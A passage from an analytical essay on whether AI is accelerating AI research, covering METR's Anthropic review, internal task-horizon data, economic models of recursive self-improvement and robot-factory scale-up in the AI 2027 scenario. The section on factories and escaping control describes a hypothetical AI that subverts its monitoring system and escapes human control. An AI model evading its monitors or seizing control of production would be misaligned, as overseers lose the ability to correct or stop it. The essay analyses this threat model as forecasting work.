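With a total of 1.9 and a share of 0.8, this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The answer changes a good deal within the ranges METR considers plausible:

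| Total acceleration | If AI accounts for 50% of it | If AI accounts for 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

The top row would have surprised few people. Zvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. But 1.7x was far outside what the AI Futures Project had expected. Its most aggressive forecast came from Kokotajlo, who in August put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

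The project calls this five months ahead of *AI 2027* because it compares the 1.7x with the point when AI speeds up overall progress by that much in the scenario, around spring 2027. The superhuman coder arrives in the story that March and roughly doubles the overall pace. The scenario's rule of thumb gives a smaller lead. If better algorithms supply half of all progress, a 1.7x overall pace requires 2.4x algorithmic progress, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. In the story, Agent-2 triples algorithmic progress in January 2027, so Anthropic would be less than three months ahead.

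Anthropic is ahead of the scenario only in how much AI speeds up research. In the scenario, AI has taken over the coding by March 2027, whereas Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Why 1.7x acceleration takes more than 1.7x labour uplift

Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up AI progress by much less than 1.7x, because experiments and bigger training runs still need computing power.

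A simplified model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that labour and experiment compute matter equally for algorithmic progress, that the supply of compute is unaffected by AI, and that algorithms supply half of overall progress. Then

overall pace = ½ + ½ × √(labour uplift)

A labour uplift of 1.7 gives an overall pace of only 1.15. An overall pace of 1.7 takes a labour uplift of almost 6, because the square root of the uplift has to be 2.4. Kokotajlo's central estimate of coding uplift in August was 2, which would give a pace of 1.2 even if it applied to all research work. METR's finding was therefore much more surprising than if 1.7x had described staff productivity.

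The uplift needed depends on the model's assumptions. If labour counts for 70% of algorithmic progress instead of half, an uplift of about 3.5 is enough. An even smaller uplift would be enough if AI also helped researchers waste less computing power, for instance by catching a bug before a long experiment starts.

### Do the staff really get that much more done?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the simplified model, an uplift of 12 gives an overall pace of 2.2, so even an estimate this high would fit a company moving about twice as fast.

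METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answer them with little effort and one person's gain isn't the company's gain. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. METR (2025) found in a trial that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The trial used AI from early 2025, so it provides little evidence of how helpful today's models are, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions.

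Other surveys have produced lower numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview boosted output 4x, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Featured Research* lists a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because a researcher who can get a chart or a test in a minute will ask for many that weren't worth an hour's work before. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried several standard economic models and found that all of them imply a researcher uplift factor above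 2 from coding agents alone (Kwa 2026).

Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Anthropic has said that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its employees' in late 2025, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with the conclusion. An uplift of 2 is still plausible on this evidence, but that would be far below the 6 that the simplified model requires.

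Anthropic has also released a graph showing what percentage of its research tasks is at each level of automation. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. That projection assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but they may well be harder. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

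### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

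McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, and redacting may be the right decision, but outsiders still can't judge the 80% figure, which is what they most need to check. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

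METR is only partly independent of AI companies. It takes donations and accepts no payment from these companies for its evaluations, but they let it use their models for free and decide whether to give it access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether a nonprofit that needs Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up.

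But METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the overall speed-up from AI. That report described the speed-up as large but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

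METR's conclusion is also somewhat more convincing because its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration and changed their minds after seeing private data. They could still be wrong about what the data mean, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's evidence comes from the companies' records of their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths, from January to July. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its model Gemini 4 Argon. In November, OpenAI updated its figures with a longer series, more detail and a revised method.

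Naam uses these to calculate the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, which is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools the AI used. Both figures are far shorter than the task lengths people infer from benchmarks. Todd, for example, had used the AECI to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own.

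Naam also used Epoch AI's index to predict the 80% horizons METR would have measured for these models. The prediction for OpenAI was nearly nine hours, 33 times the real figure of 16 minutes. For Google it was about six hours, 41 times the real figure of nine minutes. The original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmarks by 20 months, assuming one doubling every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap, and therefore the lag, is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario would predict.

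However, the 80% horizon is a harsh measure of messy work, where tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a badly worded request. If 15% of tasks fail this way, the AI must succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. On a success curve as shallow as those METR fitted to the best models of early 2026, the 94% horizon is about a tenth of the 80% horizon. Naam corrected the OpenAI data for this problem and says that his overall conclusions hardly depend on the correction. But his 16-minute figure could change a lot if the true share of impossible tasks differs from the one he assumed.

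### Spending more on research

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because an AI company can spend money on many other things, such as researchers, more computing power for experiments, and people to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Suppose a company had been increasing these inputs by 50% a year and then increased them by 125% in a single year (these numbers are also invented). That equals two years of growth at the old rate, since 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If progress keeps pace with inputs, the company would make two years of progress in one without any help from AI.

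METR had access to headcounts and other internal figures, so its estimate of 80% deserves some weight even though nobody outside can reproduce it. But METR is much less sure of that share than of training compute. Anthropic also pays for the computing power that its AI agents use. If an economist counts this as spending and METR counts what the agents achieve as a contribution from AI, they can attribute the same part of the speed-up to different causes. They would then disagree more about how to describe the speed-up than about what happened.

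### How both sets of findings could be true

Naam's figures show how long a task AI can reliably finish, whereas METR measured how fast a company's models improve. An AI that often fails can still save its users a lot of time. Suppose an engineer gives an AI ten tasks that would each take the engineer an hour, and the AI gets half of them right. If checking each result takes ten minutes, the engineer spends 100 minutes checking and 300 minutes redoing the failures. That is 400 minutes instead of 600, a speed-up of 1.5x, even though the AI's 80% horizon is well below an hour.

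People can also correct an AI as it works, and Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants in this way. The need for correction seriously limits AI's ability to replace researchers, but AI may still make them faster, because a few corrections can take much less time than doing the whole task.

The tasks also differ, because a request from a colleague often lacks the complete instructions and grading method that come with a benchmark task. Experts in a field may also be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses. The most generous correction, dividing Naam's 33-fold gap by ten, leaves a gap of about threefold, or seven months at a four-month doubling time. Naam mentions this correction himself and doesn't think it is enough.

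These differences don't explain the slow growth at OpenAI. If AI were improving twice as fast at useful research, its success on real research tasks should climb quickly too. It did climb at OpenAI, but by Naam's measure it grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. One possible explanation is that AI is accelerating mainly at tasks that are easy to check. That would be consistent with METR's conclusion, which applies only to well-specified tasks, but the 1.7x figure would then overstate how much faster AI is getting at research as a whole.

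Anthropic may also differ from OpenAI. METR studied only Anthropic, and Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because the company has published so little. The most useful thing Anthropic could publish is a chart like OpenAI's, showing success rates on real research tasks by task length and month. If those rates rose faster after October 2025, the case for a real acceleration in research would be much stronger.

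Zvi reports that in late November OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does so. If several companies published these figures, outsiders could see whether the underlying models were improving faster everywhere or only at Anthropic, but they would still have to work out how much of the improvement was due to AI.

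## Would faster AI research keep accelerating itself?

METR's findings imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026. That could be a one-off gain, like the gain from switching to a better programming language. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

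The pace of progress alone isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast without any self-amplification. Economists have therefore tried to estimate how strong the feedback itself is.

### When does each doubling take less time?

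Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much useful AI work it gets out of a fixed number of chips, and let E be its research effort. A standard assumption, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, is

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research effort adds up. When λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets, as in the AI Futures Model. AI companies gained a lot by removing duplicated text from their training data, for example, but they can't make that discovery twice.

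As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company hires. If AI does all of it, E depends on how many AI researchers the company's chips can run, and doubling S doubles that number. With the number of chips held constant, S can take the place of E:

growth rate of S is proportional to S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

As S rises, growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. Growth can keep accelerating only if r is above 1.

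Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6, an r of 1.2 means that β is 0.5, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. An r of 0.7 means that β is about 0.86, and each doubling takes about 20% more time than the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took four months (an invented starting point).

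| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% longer | About 200 years |
| 0.7 | 20% longer | 8.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 2.5 years |
| 3.6 | 26% shorter | 1.2 years |

Nothing sudden happens when r passes 1. A company with an r of 1.2 reaches a thousandfold improvement only ten months sooner than one with an r of exactly 1. For a forecast of the next two or three years, the speed of software progress when AI takes over the research can matter as much as r.

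### How large is r?

Nobody has observed an AI company without human researchers, so all estimates of r come from research that people did. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation balances only when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of quality. It follows that

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

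If effort has to double twice for software to double once, r is 0.5.

The most recent estimate comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, based partly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

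| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

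Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The inputs are also less certain than the ranges suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, those rates correspond to an r of 0.4 and 2.1.

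The estimate of r also depends on what counts as effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and his co-authors also count computing power and assume that total effort triples each year. Dividing Tadepalli's rate of software progress by Cunningham's rate of effort growth lowers r from 1.07 to 0.84, which takes it from above the threshold to below it.

### Davidson's model and its critics

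Davidson and Houlden use r to estimate how fast and how large an explosion driven by software alone could be. Their model starts with an AI that can already do all AI research, so it leaves out the years before that. Their range for r is the one in the first table, 0.4 to 3.6. At 3.6, software improves a thousandfold in little more than a year, and at 0.4, progress practically stops.

In a model of this kind, the outcome also depends on how long the first doubling takes and how much better software can get before it reaches a limit. If the first doubling takes two months instead of four, every time in the table halves. If only five doublings are left, the explosion ends at a 32-fold improvement, however high r was at the start.

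The period before full automation could last longer than the explosion. In an earlier report, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of all cognitive tasks to 100%. The median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to a summary in *The AI explosion might never happen*.

Tadepalli thinks models like Davidson and Houlden's too readily let the number of researchers substitute for their quality. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI must both become more efficient at tasks it can already do and, at the same time, keep learning more of the tasks that still need people. If it only becomes more efficient, the remaining human tasks slow the research down, and if it only learns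 new tasks, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks, and again both need to exceed 1. He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this isn't a 49% probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Explosions occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would therefore be more useful than better data on everything else in his model.

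The second figure, 3.45, is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and task lengths, using the latter as a stand-in for the work of AI researchers. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI does much worse on that work than on benchmark tasks of the same length.

Davidson's approach may also be too cautious. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI researchers could also make their successors smarter, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than running extra copies.

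### Is the loop strong enough today?

People still do much of the research, so doubling software quality doesn't yet double research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors allow for this by multiplying three quantities:

strength of the loop = software progress per unit of research effort × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better software

If the result is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the number of people and chips stays the same. They set the first quantity, the same ratio as r, to 1. For the third, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which rises about 4.5 points when software efficiency doubles. The loop then sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, that is, if each point adds about 15%.

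Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still doubtful. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, although they think it is getting stronger.

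In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But by Cunningham and his co-authors' figures, it would need to be only a little less than twice as strong.

Much of this difference could come from staff overestimating how much AI helps them, as people tend to do. By the simplified rule in the previous section, the fourfold labour uplift they reported only doubles research effort, because experiments matter as much as labour, and the loop is 3.5 times too weak. If the true uplift was twofold, which is plausible, the loop is about seven times too weak, well within Naam's range. His estimate is therefore compatible with the method Cunningham and his co-authors used, even though their headline figure is more favourable.

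But these are averages over a period when AI went from being little use to researchers to being considerably useful. Each point on the index has probably been adding more than the one before. In Anthropic's staff polls of October 2026, the estimated uplift from the company's best internal model was double that from Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scored no more than 4.5 points higher, and research effort did double, the loop had already reached the threshold. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and labour is only part of research effort, so this calculation is no reason to think the loop had reached it. It does show that the loop, which was five times too weak on average over the period, may be closer to the threshold now.

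Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. METR's report has since put that claim in doubt, but his argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on it. Garicano and Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* But this only means β is above zero, as in every estimate in the second table. An explosion is impossible only if β is larger than λ.

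In a METR research note (2026), two of the nine economists behind Cunningham's paper call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Can extra researchers replace experiments?

The discussion of r above assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. But a company with a million brilliant AI researchers and no spare chips for experiments might learn very little.

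Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more computing power. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, which is the assumption behind the square root in the previous section, output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output only doubles, and if σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all.

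The main attempt to measure σ produced two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how AI companies' use of labour and computing power varied with their relative price. In their baseline model, the two inputs are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. In their alternative model, where useful experiments must grow along with the leading AI models, the estimate of σ is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on wages and research computing power, and Cunningham's paper, which they co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

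One reply to the alternative model is that experiments have had to grow because companies kept training larger models. If the number of chips stopped growing, the largest training runs would stop growing too, so an experiment that is big enough today would still be big enough later. Better software also reduces the computing power that some experiments need. If a company can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, it can run twice as many tests that require such a model.

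The problem with the first reply is that many algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly in large training runs. If this is inherent to algorithms, software progress would fade once the runs stopped growing. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that companies may instead have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A company with a fixed number of chips might look for and find other improvements. Past data can't distinguish these explanations, because computing power was growing the whole time.

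How companies divide their chips provides some indirect evidence. According to figures that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. By July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share going to AI coding help within the company had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI evidently considered AI labour useful enough to take chips from other uses, though the share may have started out tiny.

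I would expect shortages of computing power to weaken the loop considerably without removing it.

 49% of Tadepalli's draws produced an explosion, but his model leaves this constraint out altogether, so the share would be lower with it included.

Naam raises a related doubt in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, which reports that in experiments with many agents working in parallel, extra agents help a lot with speed but much less with solving harder problems. Naam grants that the experimental data are thin. In the equation for r, this would mean a lower λ for copies of an AI than for people, who differ from one another. If β is 0.5 and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

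The loop could also work for a while and then stall. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI makes the first process free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and his co-authors expect such spurts, and think acceleration is more likely in work that computers can check than in AI's wider abilities. A shortage of good training data could have a similar effect. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can generate and check its own practice problems in mathematics and coding, which is much harder to do in other fields. Acceleration mainly in checkable work might produce a superhuman AI researcher well before an AI that outperforms experts at everything.

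### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can also improve the chips it runs on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI develops better software, designs better chips, or helps produce more chips. The software loop is the fastest, because a company can run a better algorithm on chips it already has. A new chip design usually takes several months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes several years to build.

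Even the software loop has a minimum duration, since someone has to train the next model. Forethought's paper on the dynamics of explosions shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the duration of each loop shrinks towards zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential if it doesn't. The higher r is, the sooner this minimum matters. Suppose every new model doubles software quality, the first doubling takes four months, and no model takes less than a month to build. The company would reach that one-month limit after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, if r is 1.2, but after only about five if r is 3.6.

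More chips could keep software progress fast even if r is below 1. Suppose AI does all the research, r is 0.7, and the number of chips doubles every year. Software growth then settles at

r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of chips

which is 2.3 doublings a year. If people did the research and their number doubled every year, software would double only 0.7 times a year. Progress would be more than three times as fast with AI researchers, but it would not keep accelerating.

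AI research could keep accelerating if better AI also made the supply of chips grow faster. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how money might drive this. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled employee, it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and investors would pay for many more. In Cunningham and his co-authors' equations, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.6 needs another 0.4 from the economic loops to keep acceleration going. The economic loops are slower because they depend on construction, power supplies and chip factories, and their speed depends largely on whether AI can also speed up physical production.

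## How could AI come to run robot factories, and how fast could they multiply?

In *AI 2027*, AI first speeds up physical production by managing human workers, since it can plan a factory without having a body. Robots take over later, once those workers have built the plants that make robots.

### From car plants to robot plants

The AI Futures Project describes this route in most detail in its slowdown ending. In February 2028, AI systems design new robots much faster than human engineers could, partly by testing them in simulations. Production is slower because people still have to buy, move and install the equipment. OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion by then, buys car factories to convert and pays for them with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The factories' owners are keen to sell because they expect huge profits from the partnership.

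Inside the special economic zones, AI systems instruct workers and watch them through cameras, while other copies phone suppliers and track deliveries. By May 2028 the factories are running, and the new robots are at least as dexterous as people for most movements. Most of the robots work in factories and on building sites. Many look nothing like a person, and some are stationary machine tools.

In the race ending, most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The AI Futures Project estimates that the zones would double their economy in about a year if they made everything themselves. Trade speeds up this growth at first, because the zones can buy materials and old machines from the ordinary economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect trade to help less once the zones need more than the ordinary economy can supply.

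### Managing a factory, owning it and escaping control

An AI that tells workers what to do is a manager and doesn't have to own anything. The owner can dismiss it as long as someone else can run the plant. In the scenario, people remain the owners. OpenBrain's shareholders own the converted car plants, and outside investors put trillions of dollars into the zones and become very rich. But an owner who can't follow the AI's plans, and who gets all advice about them from the same AI, has very little say in what the factory does, even with a claim on its profits.

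People can correct an AI only if they notice that something is wrong, agree to act and have a working way to stop it. In the race ending, they never notice. By mid-2028 the AI still asks permission for major decisions, but officials almost always say yes, and it has subverted the system meant to monitor it. The AI Futures Project puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, months before the robot factories exist. In the slowdown ending, very similar factories operate under a committee that can still give orders.

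So the factories make the loss of control in this story much harder to reverse, though they don't cause it. An AI that turned on people would lose its electricity and materials if human workers still ran the power stations and mines, but not if it had enough robots to do that work. The share of essential work that still needs people would therefore be a better warning sign than the number of robots.

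### Is a million robots a month plausible?

The AI Futures Project starts from American car production and assumes that a converted plant can make about as many robots as it made cars. Its figure of a million cars a month is slightly high. American plants built between 10 and 11 million vehicles in 2023, or just under 900,000 a month, including pickups and other trucks.

The one-for-one swap is reasonable. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoid robots per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles in a car plant. They took the robot figure from one company's target for one factory and cut it by 40% to be conservative. They estimate that making a million humanoids a month would take about 24 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

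The timing is harder to defend. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts buying car plants in February 2028, and the zones are producing robots by May. Denain and Rivière find that retooling an American car plant takes six to ten months, so the first plants would be ready between August and December.

Parts could be a worse problem than buildings. Most joints of a humanoid robot contain a precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. If robot makers bought every suitable reducer the world produces, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. A million a month would be 24 times that rate, and a converted car plant would stand idle without reducers.

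Denain and Rivière also work through a case close to the scenario, in which demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 and people manage the expansion. They think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030, and that more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. In the scenario's race ending, production reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028. AI managers would therefore have to complete in one year an expansion that people might not complete in three, at every supplier as well as in the robot factories.

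However, the scenario's million robots a month include driverless vehicles and fixed machines, many of which need fewer reducers. The world already makes more than two million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners. Scoring a forecast of "a million robots a month" therefore requires first deciding which machines count.

### The wartime comparison

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to outpace the wartime conversion of American car factories to making planes and tanks by a factor of five. TBPN Digest's summary of the scenario, *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), gives a more specific comparison, saying that the United States went from making no bombers to making one an hour in three years.

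That is roughly what happened at one plant, Ford's Willow Run in Michigan. Ford began building it in 1941, and by 1944 it was making about one B-24 bomber an hour. But Willow Run was a new factory on farmland, so we can learn little from it about converting a car plant. Ford also had a head start, because Consolidated Aircraft had already designed and flown the B-24. The country as a whole didn't start from zero either, since several companies were making bombers before Ford joined them.

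Growth rates make a better comparison. According to Denain and Rivière, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the wartime expansion, up from 1.25-fold before it. Annual growth in tank production rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. Going from 100,000 robots a month to a million would take 2.2 years at the fighters' pace and 1.5 years at the tanks' pace. Dividing those times by five gives about four to five months, which fits the slowdown ending's projection that this increase would take from February 2028 to the middle of that year. The scenario's numbers are consistent with each other, but they all depend on the factor of five.

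The evidence for that factor is thin. The AI Futures Project cites a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time, but takes it "with a massive grain of salt". A data centre is also easier to build quickly because other companies already make the equipment that goes in it, whereas a robot maker that has run out of reducers needs someone to build the machines that make them. The American synthetic rubber industry may be a closer parallel. It took four years to build from almost nothing, even with massive government funding and wartime urgency. At five times that speed, it would still have taken almost ten months.

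Denain and Rivière point out that the wartime record could be too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. A government at war can order whole industries to change what they make, which an AI company can't do. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product on Denain and Rivière's list, so companies would have stronger reasons to remove each bottleneck.

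### Could AI managers make people ten times as productive?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually atomic-scale machines assemble almost anything physics allows. Forethought expects the process to run more slowly than an intelligence explosion and to start later, because companies have far more records of office work than of manual work to train AI on. The post is a rough research note, and Forethought warns that it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

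Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. It multiplies factors of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run companies and 2 for people moving from office to manual jobs, then rounds the product of 12 down to 10.

The first factor comes from studies in which the best workers in a company produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI would have to make every worker as good as the best to get the full gain. Instructions through a headset could reduce mistakes and wasted movement, but they can't give a worker more strength or years of practice. A faster worker on an assembly line may also just wait longer for the next part.

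The factor of 3 is the gap between top companies and average ones. Some of that gap comes from management, which AI could improve everywhere. But top companies may also have newer machines and better staff, and AI advice can't provide newer machines. If top companies are ahead partly because they employ the best workers, Forethought has counted the same advantage twice.

The problem with the last factor is the simplest. Doubling the number of workers doubles output only if there are also twice as many tools, or if the extra workers can use the existing tools at night.

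If AI instead achieved 1.5, 2 and 1.3 (invented numbers), the combined gain would be about fourfold. That would still be extraordinary, but it equals only two doublings, compared with 3.3 for a tenfold gain. It would also be a one-time gain, because once everyone works as well as possible, further growth has to come from more machines.

### How soon would the robots double?

The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take if AI could control robots as skillfully as people control their bodies.

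One method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment hold. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. The method leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on.

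The other method estimates how long a robot takes to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to one or two years, because fast growth would require new factories and rushing their construction is expensive. It then lowers the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. These adjustments are guesses, and they affect the final estimate more than the original calculation does. Each robot's work would also be worth less than $240,000 if millions of robots competed for the same jobs.

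Kokotajlo and Lifland instead compare a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. But it gets its steel and many of its parts from other plants, which a robot economy would also have to reproduce.

Forethought estimates in its main text that the first doubling would take around a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The longer estimate fits history better, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

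### Why later doublings might be shorter

Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, a pattern known as an experience curve. If a robot takes half as much work and material to make, the same robots can build twice as many new ones in a year. Forethought therefore expects the growth rate to double each time the cost halves.

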